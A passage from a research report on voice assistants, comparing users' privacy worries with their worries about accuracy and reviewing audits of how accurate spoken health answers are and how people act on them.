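Participants were less confident about other information. They generally thought a speaker was good for simple facts that nobody would dispute, but preferred a screen for complicated subjects so they could compare answers. Some had noticed mistakes, such as speakers still naming Boris Johnson as prime minister after the Conservative leadership contest of summer 2022. Only about a quarter were sure where their speaker's information came from, and most had never thought about it. Their views about accuracy affected what they asked the speaker more than how much they worried about accuracy.

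Surveys from the past two years don't show how much more people worry about privacy than about accuracy. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a survey of 7,533 British adults in autumn 2025, in which 54% used AI tools and 72% were confident in judging the accuracy of what they found online. *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that in December 2025, between 63% and 70% of adults at least somewhat trusted chatbots to be accurate on subjects such as health, elections and the law. In the same survey, 70% were concerned about the risks of language models, but that figure covers every kind of risk, so we can't use it to compare the two worries. People seem to worry more about false information when they are asked about chatbots. *Large Language Models in the UK* cites other research in which people worried that these systems would spread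 it.

### A common worry that changes little

People who choose privacy from a list may not worry about it much. Few of Ofcom's participants raised any concerns before the agency asked, and several said they would not have thought about these issues if they had not taken part.

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, studied 17 American smart speaker owners and 17 people who had decided against buying one. They recruited participants without mentioning privacy. The owners kept a diary for a week in 2017, then expressed few privacy concerns in interviews at home. Some thought their conversations were too dull to interest anyone. The owners largely trusted the speaker companies, mainly because they could not have used the speaker otherwise. Many non-owners saw no use for a speaker or distrusted the companies.

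*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* reports a similar difference among 65 staff at two American universities. Non-users rated their concern about voice assistants at 3.32 out of 5, and users rated theirs at 2.75, although both groups worried equally about privacy in general. The people most troubled by the microphone may therefore never buy a speaker, so surveys of owners would miss them. Such surveys could also miss people who gave up their speaker because its answers were poor.

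Even among owners, the share who worry depends heavily on the question. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 American owners in February 2019. A browser extension played each owner five randomly chosen recordings that Amazon or Google had stored from their speaker. The researchers avoided the word "privacy" until the end, when they asked whether owners had ever had any privacy concerns about the device, and only 28% said yes.

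Three months later, National Public Media, which sells sponsorship for the American broadcaster NPR, surveyed 812 owners. Of these, 58% agreed that they worried about hackers using the speaker to reach their home or personal information, and 51% were bothered that it was always listening. Malkin and colleagues may have put off the most cautious owners by asking them to install a browser extension. The type of question probably explains part of the difference too, since it is easier to agree with a suggested worry than to recall one of your own. If a survey asked owners whether they worried that their speaker might give them false information, many would probably agree, including some who had never thought about it.

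*Privacy and smart speakers* (Lutz and Newlands, 2021) reports an October 2019 survey that asked British smart speaker owners to rate seven kinds of privacy concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). The 336 people with Amazon or Google speakers worried least about other members of their household, at about 1.7. They worried most about outside contractors and the developers of add-on apps, but even these concerns scored only around 3 ("moderate").

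They did little to protect themselves. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), technical precautions such as muting or unplugging the speaker averaged 1.76, and social ones such as avoiding sensitive topics averaged 1.44. Nearly three-quarters never turned the speaker off for a private conversation. People who were more worried about Amazon or Google took more precautions, but people more worried about contractors did not, even though contractors were among the greatest concerns.

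If owners who dislike being overheard seldom press the mute button, then owners who seldom check an answer may not be confident that it is right. Muting and checking both take effort and interrupt something convenient. About a third of Ofcom's participants struggled to find their speaker's privacy settings or could not find them, even when the agency asked them to look.

Some privacy measures also help people check answers. Some of Ofcom's participants searched on their phones instead of asking the speaker, to limit what it heard, and presumably saw more than one source. Among the owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed, a common reason for looking through old recordings was to see how the speaker had interpreted their words after it gave a strange reply. That can reveal a misheard question, but not a false answer to a question the speaker heard correctly. More than half of the owners didn't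 know they could look at their recordings.

### Trusting Alexa but not Amazon

Some people worry a lot about privacy and use a smart speaker anyway. Hertog and Fetterolf, of Oxford and Stanford, interviewed 16 American Alexa users between November 2020 and July 2021. All were in their twenties or thirties and had no children. According to Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment*, most had received the device as a gift or through a promotion, which helps explain why people who distrusted Amazon had one of its speakers at home.

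They managed their distrust in three ways. One was to treat Alexa as somebody separate from Amazon. They tended to say "she" when they were pleased with the assistant and "it" when they discussed data collection, which they blamed on Amazon. One participant, quoted in Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022), said, "we hate Jeff Bezos, but we separate Alexa from Jeff Bezos".

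Another was resignation. Users disapproved of companies collecting their data but thought it was inevitable, and many believed their phones had already exposed them. They also set limits, such as keeping Alexa out of certain rooms or switching it off during some conversations, though only a minority unplugged or deactivated it.

These interviews support the idea that trusting a company's motives is different from trusting its competence. Someone can believe that Amazon wants to exploit what it hears in the kitchen and still trust its engineers to make Alexa give the right boiling point of water. The German students and staff who rated Amazon and Google as highly competent but did not much like them made the same distinction. Because privacy worries are mostly about motives and accuracy worries are mostly about competence, a person can have one without the other.

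However, the two worries are hard to separate when a company could profit from the answer. Some of Ofcom's participants were suspicious of news sources chosen by the speaker's maker because they thought a news organisation might have paid to be chosen. Some participants in Wardle and colleagues' study suspected Amazon of steering them towards its own products. People seem more likely to suspect a company of slanting an answer than of making an honest mistake, although believing either answer would leave them equally misinformed.

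Hertog and Fetterolf asked how people live with distrust of Amazon, not whether they believed what Alexa told them. Their sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of these strategies is. The resignation is not unusual, though, since Ofcom and *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* both describe people who thought they could no longer avoid surveillance.

### Why eavesdropping is easier to worry about

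A listening microphone is easy to imagine and seems to leave evidence. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, a minority of owners had ever had privacy concerns, and a frequent cause was the speaker activating when nobody had called it. One of Ofcom's participants talked about getting a dog and then saw adverts for pet food and pet insurance. He concluded that Alexa had been listening, although he might have seen the adverts for some other reason. Listeners get no such hint that an answer is false unless they already know better. Misunderstood instructions came third on Ofcom's list, which also makes sense because people can hear at once that the speaker has played the wrong song.

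But much of what happens to a recording is as hard to notice as a false answer. Fewer than half of the speaker owners Malkin and colleagues studied knew that the companies kept their recordings indefinitely. When the researchers played owners their recordings and asked about permanent storage, the owners found it unacceptable for nearly half of the recordings. Many had evidently not worried about storage because they did not know about it. Owners might react similarly if they heard their speaker's wrong answers alongside the correct ones, but the study did not test this.

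News coverage may have helped people imagine who was listening. Early in 2019, journalists reported that Amazon staff listened to some Alexa recordings to improve the system. In a survey Malkin and colleagues finished before this became public, participants already considered review by an employee unacceptable for 31% of the recordings, compared with 15% for review by a computer program. When Lutz and Newlands ran their survey that October, contractors listening to private conversations caused more concern than any other item. They suggest that the media had made people aware of such risks.

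The timing fits, but the surveys took place in different countries and asked different questions. Malkin and colleagues' participants also disliked the idea before they could have read about it, so the coverage probably made an existing unease more specific. Owners might mention accuracy more often now, because Ofcom did its research before the 2023 and 2024 reports that Alexa had repeated false claims about an American election and credited falsehoods to fact-checkers.

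Another possible explanation is that most questions are trivial. In National Public Media's survey, 77% of owners had asked for music in the past week, 75% had asked for the weather, and 74% had asked a general question. If the general question was about an actor's age, a wrong answer would not have harmed them.

But people give the same reason for not worrying about privacy. One of Ofcom's participants was not too worried about her data because she only asked about things like recipes and the weather. Many of the owners Malkin and colleagues studied saw no reason to delete recordings of such ordinary requests. If trivial use makes people less worried about both accuracy and privacy, it can't by itself explain why they worry more about privacy.

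Users may also worry more about privacy partly because they can choose what they ask an assistant but have less control over what it hears. A woman who doesn't trust Alexa on medicines can avoid its mistakes about them by not asking. But the microphone can still pick up her conversation about medicines with her husband, unless she takes a step such as muting the speaker or moving to another room.

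People may also expect to recognise a false answer when they hear one, whereas hardly anyone would expect to know whether a contractor was listening. The 72% of British adults who felt able to judge accuracy online were thinking about the internet in general, but if they are as confident about their speakers, they have little reason to worry about false answers. This explanation is a guess, since Ofcom did not connect people's confidence with their concerns about smart speakers.

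### What researchers have asked

Part of the gap may come from what researchers have studied. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) examined 117 papers, nearly all from before the end of 2021. Privacy was the most common subject, and the reviewers singled out misinformation as neglected. Surveys and experiments have therefore produced far more figures on how people feel about the microphone than on how they feel about wrong answers.

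The review may exaggerate the imbalance, because its search terms included "privacy", "transparency" and "accountability" but not "misinformation" or "accuracy". The reviewers added 22 papers they already knew about, but could still have missed studies of wrong answers whose authors did not describe them as ethics research. The balance may also differ between fields. *Delivering Perinatal Health Information via a Voice Interactive App (SMILE)*, a study of a voice app for new and expectant mothers, cites a review that found few voice assistant studies reporting privacy or security concerns.

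Ofcom's *Voice assistants research 2024 technical report* deals mainly with how much people use voice assistants, particularly for radio. It also set out to assess accuracy, meaning how often an assistant plays the radio station that the user requested. That measure makes sense for a broadcasting regulator, but it covers a mistake that listeners can hear immediately, and it doesn't show whether an assistant's answers are true. The trade publication RedTech later reported that about 60% of smart speaker users had experienced playback errors, but the other 40% could still have heard many false answers.

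But researchers' interest in privacy can't explain the whole gap. People repeatedly raised concerns about being listened to in Ofcom's forum and focus groups, not just in answers to the prepared list. Ofcom had set out to explore privacy, which may have encouraged this, but participants were also free to complain about wrong answers, and some did. Privacy would probably still have come first on a better list, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

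### When the subject is health

People seem to care more about accuracy when they ask about health. *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)* describes research with older African American and Black adults who were looking for information about Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The participants stressed the need to know where health information came from, which the researchers attribute to a history of mistrust of medical institutions. They also judged information with others in their community rather than relying on a single answer.

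Privacy mattered to participants too, but they found the study's voice assistant and chatbot less intrusive than Siri or Alexa. The researchers suggest that participants knew these were different from commercial products. If so, much of the worry about privacy may come from distrust of a particular company, whereas listeners need to know the source of medical advice no matter who makes the device.

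Newer research also found both concerns. In *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (2026), Singh and Martin-Hammond held eight workshops with nine older adults and family caregivers about assistants that might help with care at home. Participants raised privacy, transparency, trust, cost and people's independence, but they were discussing future assistants, not answers they had received.

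People also have more to keep private when it comes to health. In *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021) questioned 55 patients taking part in research on using voice assistants to detect early cognitive decline. Their average age was 73, and about half had mild cognitive impairment. Although 71% believed that their data was used with consent, 85% thought it needed to be highly protected. So accuracy does not necessarily replace privacy as the main worry, and people may worry more about both.

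These three studies involved mainly older people, but younger adults may think similarly. The people Wardle and colleagues observed included younger adults, and many criticised the sources behind Alexa's answers about health. But the researchers repeatedly asked them whether they trusted the information, whereas Ofcom's list included privacy and had no item about wrong answers. Both sets of questions probably influenced which worry people talked about.

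### How a survey could measure the gap

A better survey would begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, bothers you about your smart speaker?", before mentioning privacy or accuracy. It would then list possible concerns in random order and with matching wording, such as "Someone might listen to my conversations without my knowing" and "The speaker might tell me something false without my knowing".

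For each item, respondents would rate how likely the event is and how bad it would be. Someone may think that false answers are common but harmless, and that a stranger listening is unlikely but would be horrible. Asking people for their three greatest concerns hides this difference. The survey would also need to specify what the assistant was asked about, because a person may not care about a wrong football score but care very much about a wrong dose of medicine.

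The survey should ask what people did on a particular occasion rather than whether they usually check answers. It could ask about the last fact they heard from the speaker, what they did next and whether a phone was within reach. It could also ask whether they muted the speaker for their last private conversation near it. The survey should include people who have never owned a speaker and people who have stopped using one. It should also record which assistant each owner has, since Alexa+ and the older Alexa may cause different worries.

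Finally, the survey could ask owners how many wrong answers they would expect in 100 questions on a given subject, and researchers could ask the same assistant similar questions and count its mistakes. If the assistant gets 15 in 100 wrong, an owner who expects two mistakes may be unworried because they trust it too much, while one who expects 15 may be just as unworried because they never ask it anything important.

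## How accurate spoken answers to health questions are

Researchers have often counted voice assistants' mistakes on health questions, where they can check the answers against official guidelines. However, most tests of spoken answers are several years old, and much of the evidence on newer systems comes from chatbots that people type to.

### How an accuracy audit works

An accuracy audit puts a set list of questions to an assistant and compares the replies with a trusted reference. *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression* describes a typical audit from February 2020. The researchers took 14 common questions about depression after childbirth from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which also publishes answers to them. They played one researcher's recordings of the questions to Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. To prevent personalized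 replies, they reset the phones and used a new account with no search history.

Small differences in how a question is worded can change the answer. For *Voice Assistants’ Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023), Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues had 466 American smartphone users, most of them using Siri, ask two questions in April 2021 and send in screenshots of the replies. When they asked "Is the COVID vaccine safe?", 90% got a direct answer, nearly always reassuring, but 93% got only a list of websites when they asked "Should I get the COVID vaccine?" The researchers rated the tone of the replies, not their accuracy, but an accuracy audit that used only one of these questions would have given a very incomplete picture.

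Accuracy also varies with the source of the questions. *Comparison of the accuracy and reliability of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini* tested typed chatbots on questions about HIV. Gemini's answers were completely correct for 88% of questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but for only 35% of those based on guidelines. They were completely correct for 87% of questions from social media, which are probably closest to what people ask at home.

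Experts can disagree about even a good standard for judging answers. Hong, Folcarelli and colleagues (2021), in *Voice Assistants and Cancer Screening*, marked replies against the guidelines of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel. But Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) points out that experts disagree about the age at which screening for some cancers should start. An assistant could therefore lose marks for repeating the advice of another respected medical body.

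Researchers also have to decide how to score an assistant that gives no answer, and for the older assistants this decision often affected the accuracy score more than anything else.

### What the older audits found

In May 2020, Hong and colleagues asked four voice assistants whether they should get screened for each of 11 types of cancer. Two researchers each put all 11 questions to every assistant, for 22 replies per assistant. They counted a reply as accurate if it did not contradict the screening guidelines and gave the same age to start screening.

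Google Assistant's spoken replies were accurate 64% of the time and Cortana's 45%. Siri and Alexa scored zero, but neither said anything false. Siri displayed websites without speaking an answer, and Alexa kept replying, "Hm, I don't know that".

Some of Google Assistant's and Cortana's failures weren't false statements either. Hong and colleagues sorted the failures by reason, such as giving irrelevant information or leaving out the starting age. No single reason accounted for more than four of the 22 replies from either assistant, so at most four from each contradicted the guidelines. Google Assistant's accuracy was therefore 64%, even though at most 18% of its answers contradicted the guidelines.

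Counting silence as a failure makes sense when measuring how useful an assistant is, especially to someone who can't see the screen. But silence can't mislead people who trust the assistant too much.

In a study published in 2020, University of Alberta researchers found that Google Home's first aid advice matched guidelines 56% of the time and Alexa's 19%. These assistants also mostly retrieved their answers.

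For *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions* (2021), Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues collected common questions from health websites about six chronic conditions, including diabetes, lung cancer and kidney disease. They had medical specialists rate how often patients ask each question, and kept ten for each condition. In early 2021, they played the 60 questions to smart speakers in a meeting room in Zurich. If a speaker failed to answer, they tried again, then switched to a different synthetic voice, and finally asked in person. They counted a reply only if the assistant spoke it without sending the user to a screen.

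Google's speaker answered all 60 questions, Amazon's 45 and Apple's 13. Alexa answered questions about lung cancer most often, although nine months earlier it had failed to answer any of Hong and colleagues' questions about cancer screening. The questions, devices and dates all differed, so comparing the results can't show how much Alexa had improved.

Bérubé and colleagues then checked whether the answers came from expert sources, such as government agencies, medical charities and medical journals. Expert sources supplied 75% of the answers from Google's speaker, 62% of Alexa's and only one of Siri's 13. For comparison, the researchers typed the same questions into Google Search and checked the answer box above the results. The box answered 48 questions, 69% of them from expert sources. By this measure, Google's speaker did no worse than the answer box.

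An answer from an expert source can still be wrong, and Bérubé and colleagues did not check whether the answers in their study were accurate. In Hong and colleagues' study, 69% of the web pages from non-profit organisations matched the screening guidelines, compared with 61% of those from for-profit sites. Only 28 results came from for-profit sites, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the non-profit pages that did not match may simply have left out the starting age.

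An assistant can also misreport a good source. In Full Fact's tests, Alexa credited false claims to fact-checkers, including one that the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no evidence that mpox exists. An audit of only the source's reputation would have missed this error.

### When the assistant mishears the medicine

Someone who asks a voice assistant about a medicine has to pronounce its name, and the assistant has to recognise it, while someone typing the question can copy the name from the packet.

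In *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 people saying the names of the 50 medicines that American pharmacies dispensed most often. They played the recordings to the older assistants and noted how often each assistant recognised the name.

| Assistant | Brand names recognised | Generic names recognised | Generic names recognised when pronounced fully correctly |
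|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 91.8% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| Siri | 58.5% | 51.2% | 73.7% |
| Alexa | 54.6% | 45.5% | 66.7% |

People pronounced the generic names fully correctly only 56% of the time, so the last column overstates how well the assistants do. Even with perfect pronunciation, Alexa failed to recognise a third of the names. Twelve participants had a foreign accent, and Alexa recognised 42% of the names they said, compared with 53% for the others. Siri also did worse with foreign accents, while Google Assistant showed no clear difference.

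Some of these errors would be easy to spot. Alexa transcribed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as "a tour of staten", and a user would notice if the reply was about Staten Island. Mistaking one medicine for another is more dangerous. Suppose a man asks about the side effects of hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and the assistant transcribes it as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. If the reply is only "It may make you drowsy", he cannot tell that it is about the wrong drug. Someone marking only the answer might even count it as correct, because it is true of hydroxyzine.

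The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy counts every word equally, so it can hide errors in medical terms. If the software gets 19 words of a 20-word question right, the transcript is 95% correct even if the wrong word is the name of the medicine. For this reason, *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes measuring errors separately on a fixed list of 19,373 medical terms.

Newer speech recognition is probably much better than what Palanica and colleagues tested, but *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) still reports substantially more errors with Nigerian-accented speech. It gives the example of "hypertension" being transcribed as "high tension".

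Language models may be able to repair some of this damage. *MedSpeak* (2026) describes a research system that corrects a transcript before answering, using a map of medical terms that includes which ones sound alike. It got 93.4% of spoken medical questions right, compared with 92.5% for a specially trained model that received the exact text. Mishearing therefore need not reduce accuracy much, at least on test questions. No one seems to have published a test of how well Alexa+ or Siri AI recognises the names of medicines.

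### Two comparisons that are older than they look

*Siri, should I take this pill?*, published in the New Zealand nursing magazine *Kaitiaki* in May 2026, describes a test of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on medicines and natural remedies. Researchers from Auckland University of Technology ran the test in 2022, so it covers the older assistants.

Researchers asked three voice assistants 50 questions about ten remedies, such as whether garlic is safe with the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. Siri understood and answered 96%, Google Assistant 86% and Alexa 42%. None of them recognised "warfarin", a drug that makes blood less likely to clot, so the researchers had to say "blood thinners" instead. A patient who knew only the drug's name might not have thought to do that. Of the ten questions about interactions with other medicines, Siri answered eight, Google Assistant five and Alexa none.

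A nurse and a pharmacist scored each reply out of six. Alexa averaged 4.9 on the questions it answered, but 2.1 across all 50 questions. Depending on which average they used, someone could call Alexa fairly reliable or nearly useless.

The scores also measured more than accuracy. An assistant earned one point for answering, one for using a source with little commercial bias, and up to two for the quality of the evidence. Only the last two points depended on whether the answer agreed with the New Zealand Formulary, a reference guide to medicines, so a wrong answer from an excellent source could still score four out of six. The researchers said the answers were generally accurate when the assistant understood the question, but an average of 4.9 isn't enough to show that.

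In *Exploring artificial intelligence-powered virtual assistants to understand their potential*, Langston, Hattakitjamroen and colleagues (2025) compared both generations by asking older adults' questions to Alexa, Google Assistant, ChatGPT-4 and Bard, a Google chatbot built on a large language model. Alexa's responses were inaccurate 60% of the time and Bard's 6%.

That is a tenfold difference, but the questions were about Medicare (the American public insurance for older people), long-term care insurance, and how to find services, rather than medical advice. Bard was also no longer new by 2025, since Google had renamed it Gemini in early 2024. The comparison suggests that language models brought a large improvement well before they reached smart speakers, at least on questions of this kind.

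Bard also added a lot of information nobody had asked for. Langston and colleagues rated 79% of its responses as high in supplementary information, compared with 37% for ChatGPT-4 and 20% or less for the older assistants. Extra detail makes a spoken answer harder to remember and adds statements that could be wrong.

### The assistants on sale now

NewsGuard's very small audit of February 2026 seems to be the only published test of current voice products that touches on health. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *Risky AI* that five of the audit's 20 false claims were about health, including the claim that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe. The testers put each claim to Alexa+, ChatGPT's voice mode and Gemini Live in three ways, so each assistant received 15 health requests. Gemini Live repeated a false claim once, and the other two never did.

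Alexa+ repeated none of the 20 claims, however the testers phrased the request. When they simply asked whether a claim was true, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on one claim in 20 (5%), according to The Decoder.

These results are encouraging, but NewsGuard passed an assistant if it either corrected the claim or declined to answer, whereas Hong and colleagues counted not answering as a failure. Alexa+ would have got the same perfect score if it had said "I don't know that" to everything, as the old Alexa did about cancer screening. Instead, it often explained why a claim was false.

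Five health claims are also too few to reveal a moderate error rate. An assistant that repeated one in five such claims would have about a one-in-three chance of answering five neutral questions without a mistake. NewsGuard also chose falsehoods that were already circulating, so an assistant that searches the web may well find articles debunking them. It may not find such a direct answer to whether someone can take a particular cough syrup with a particular antidepressant.

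No one seems to have published a health audit of Gemini for Home or Siri AI, which Apple released only in September 2026. There also seems to be no broader health audit of Alexa+ or the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Tests of typed chatbots fill part of this gap, but their results vary widely. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts judged 49.6% of the responses problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they acknowledged that their adversarial questions may have exaggerated the problem.

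Everyday questions produced better results, with accuracy of nearly 76% in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. In that study, 34 students and staff wrote 212 health prompts and nine doctors judged the replies, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors*. But the models included ChatGPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3, which were far behind the best models by the time the results came out.

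The more recent ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, did badly on a harder task. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave it descriptions of medical cases and compared its advice with doctors' judgements. It underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, according to KFF's *Companies expand AI health offerings even as accuracy questions remain*. It recognised clear emergencies such as strokes but struggled with subtler ones, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. OpenAI objected that people normally use the service in a conversation, where they can add details. That is a reasonable objection to a test of single replies, but a conversation would only help users who thought to mention the right details.

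Spoken versions of these systems may be less accurate than typed ones. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a strong text model completed 85% of a set of tasks, while the best voice system completed 51% with clear audio and 38% with background noise and varied accents. None of the tasks concerned health. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four models were less accurate when they heard questions than when they received them as text, but one kind of logic puzzle accounted for most of the gap. Asking a simple question about paracetamol aloud may therefore make the answer only slightly less accurate. Since those tests, OpenAI has also connected ChatGPT's voice mode to stronger text models, which should narrow the gap.

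### How often current models guess

When an assistant lacks the information to answer a question, it can decline or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess, using written questions in six fields, including health. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

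In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ widely in how readily they guess. The rate can also vary with a model's effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists it at 4% at medium effort.

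These hallucination rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best overall score, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because about 12 of every 21 questions it didn't answer correctly got a wrong answer.

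In 2020, Alexa answered no questions about cancer screening correctly, but its hallucination rate was zero because it never guessed. A low hallucination rate is valuable only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

OpenAI's models have become less prone to guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that their rate of guessing had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable with these figures, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

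We can't apply these rates directly to a smart speaker. The benchmark tests how well models recall difficult facts, mostly outside health, whereas an assistant may search the web before answering an ordinary question about ibuprofen. The assistant may also run a different model or give it less time to work. But ChatGPT's voice mode can use GPT-6 Astra, and a listener has no good way to tell which of its answers are guesses.

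### Whether rarer errors are harder to suspect

People can become wary only of failures they notice. Many of the older assistants' failures were obvious, as when Alexa said it didn't know. A language model can usually give a fluent, relevant answer, so more of its remaining errors are likely to look like correct answers.

ChatGPT Health's results show how an easy test could lead people to trust answers that need more checking. A careful person might describe a typical stroke to it, see that it gave the right advice, and reasonably conclude that it could recognise an emergency. That person would then be more likely to believe it about a subtler case, where it was much less reliable.

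Even so, fewer errors should usually leave people with fewer false beliefs. If people had believed half of Alexa's wrong answers in Langston and colleagues' comparison, Alexa would have misled them 30 times out of 100 questions. Bard gave only six wrong answers, so it could have misled them at most six times. It would have misled them more often than Alexa only if they had believed fewer than one in ten of Alexa's wrong answers.

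That calculation assumes that people ask both assistants the same number of questions, which seems unlikely. Someone whose speaker keeps saying it doesn't know may give up after five health questions in a year. If a better assistant leads the same person to ask 100, a 60% error rate on five questions produces three wrong answers, while a 6% rate on 100 produces six. The person may also move from asking what a remedy is for to asking whether chest pain can wait until morning.

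No listeners took part in the audits, so we can't tell from them how often people would suspect these errors. The audits do suggest that companies can keep some of the warning signs. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed when it did not know a fact, and an assistant that did the same with questions about medicines would let people know when it didn't know the answer.

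## What people do with a spoken answer to a health question

Accuracy audits check only the assistant's reply, but harm depends on what the listener does next. People may ignore a false answer, or make a bad decision after a correct one because their question left out a relevant detail. To study this, researchers have to give people an assistant and ask what they would do with its advice. Most recent studies of this kind use typed chatbots, and the most detailed one on voice assistants dates from 2018.

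### Medical decisions with the older assistants

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 American adults imaginary medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. With each assistant, participants tried two problems about medicines and one emergency. In one, they had to choose something for a headache while allergic to nuts, asthmatic and on a blood thinner. In another, a friend at dinner was struggling to breathe and her face looked puffy.

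Participants read a description of the problem. The researchers then took it away, leaving only a card with any medical terms. Participants had five minutes to question the assistant in their own words before saying what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, from none to death. Nobody was harmed, because the problems were imaginary and nobody acted on their decision.

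Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks. In the others, they gave up or ran out of time.

| Assistant | Tasks | Decisions | Potentially harmful | Potentially fatal | Harmful, share of all tasks | Harmful, share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 | 16% | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 | 21% | 27% |
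| All three | 394 | 168 | 49 | 27 | 12% | 29% |

(The potentially fatal decisions are included in the potentially harmful ones.)

The 27 potentially fatal decisions make up 16% of all decisions but only 7% of all tasks. The 16% is the risk once someone has found something to act on, while the 7% also counts tasks where people found nothing. Which assistant looks worst also depends on the measure. Siri led to potentially harmful decisions in the largest share of tasks, but Google Assistant had the largest share of decisions that were potentially harmful.

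Alexa looks almost harmless across all tasks because it rarely gave participants anything to act on. Whether that protects people depends on what they do after giving up. Someone who then calls a pharmacist is safer than someone who guesses, but the experiment didn't measure what participants did next.

Neither percentage measures the risk in ordinary use. Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that were dangerous to get wrong and required several facts, which they acknowledge were beyond the assistants' abilities. They also had no comparison group working without an assistant, so we can't tell whether people would have decided better on their own.

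### How one participant reached a dangerous decision

One problem was whether it was safe to take ginseng for the immune system while on Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin. A participant asked Alexa to define ginseng, and Alexa described an aromatic root that people believe has medicinal powers. The participant then asked Alexa to define Coumadin, and Alexa correctly called it an anticoagulant, used to prevent or treat blood clots. Finally, the participant said "FDA ginseng", apparently hoping to hear the American drug regulator's view of it. Alexa had no answer. The participant decided ginseng was probably safe to take.

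The doctor and pharmacist rated this decision as potentially fatal, although Alexa had said nothing false. An audit would have recorded two correct answers and one response truthfully saying that Alexa had no answer. The participant needed to know whether ginseng and Coumadin interact but never asked, and seems to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the combination was safe.

Bickmore and colleagues attribute this error to the user, who broke the problem into parts and lost track of how they were connected. That seems a little harsh, because Alexa failed on 92% of the tasks in the experiment, and short requests for definitions were among the few requests it could handle.

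### Why participants trusted Siri most

Participants gave Siri a median trust rating of 6 out of 7, Google Assistant 4 and Alexa 1. They were also most willing to follow Siri's recommendations. Siri ran on an iPad and often displayed a list of web pages, whereas the other two ran on speakers without screens. Participants liked being able to choose among several sites and see whether Siri had understood their words. One said of the other assistants that "it was just vocal snippets".

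These are sensible reasons to trust a source, and the low rating for Alexa suggests that people notice when an assistant keeps failing. But Siri also led to 18 of the 27 potentially fatal decisions. Of all the decisions people made using Siri, 18% were potentially fatal, compared with 12% for Google Assistant.

In Bickmore and colleagues' study of voice assistants, Siri's users often had several web pages in front of them, so many of the potentially harmful decisions came from reading those pages rather than hearing an answer. According to the researchers, the links let participants choose the response closest to what they already assumed, which may have made them more confident without making them safer. This fits poorly with the view that people go wrong because a single spoken answer leaves them little to check.

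### Routes from an answer to harm

The researchers analysed 44 of the potentially harmful decisions in detail. The assistant had given incorrect information or results in only ten of them, and in another two it had given misleading information with a warning that the participant ignored. The rest mostly involved incomplete answers, or correct answers that people misunderstood or had asked for in the wrong way, so even a perfectly accurate assistant would not have prevented all 44 decisions.

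In the most common pattern, with nine cases, the participant left out something important, the assistant answered the incomplete question, and the participant acted on the answer. In four more cases, the participant began with a complete question but dropped details after the assistant failed. One participant told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen down, but Siri misheard. On the second attempt, the participant asked only what to do if a man falls down. Siri found pages about falls, and the participant decided to keep the man still and press on any bleeding, which would not help someone whose heart had stopped.

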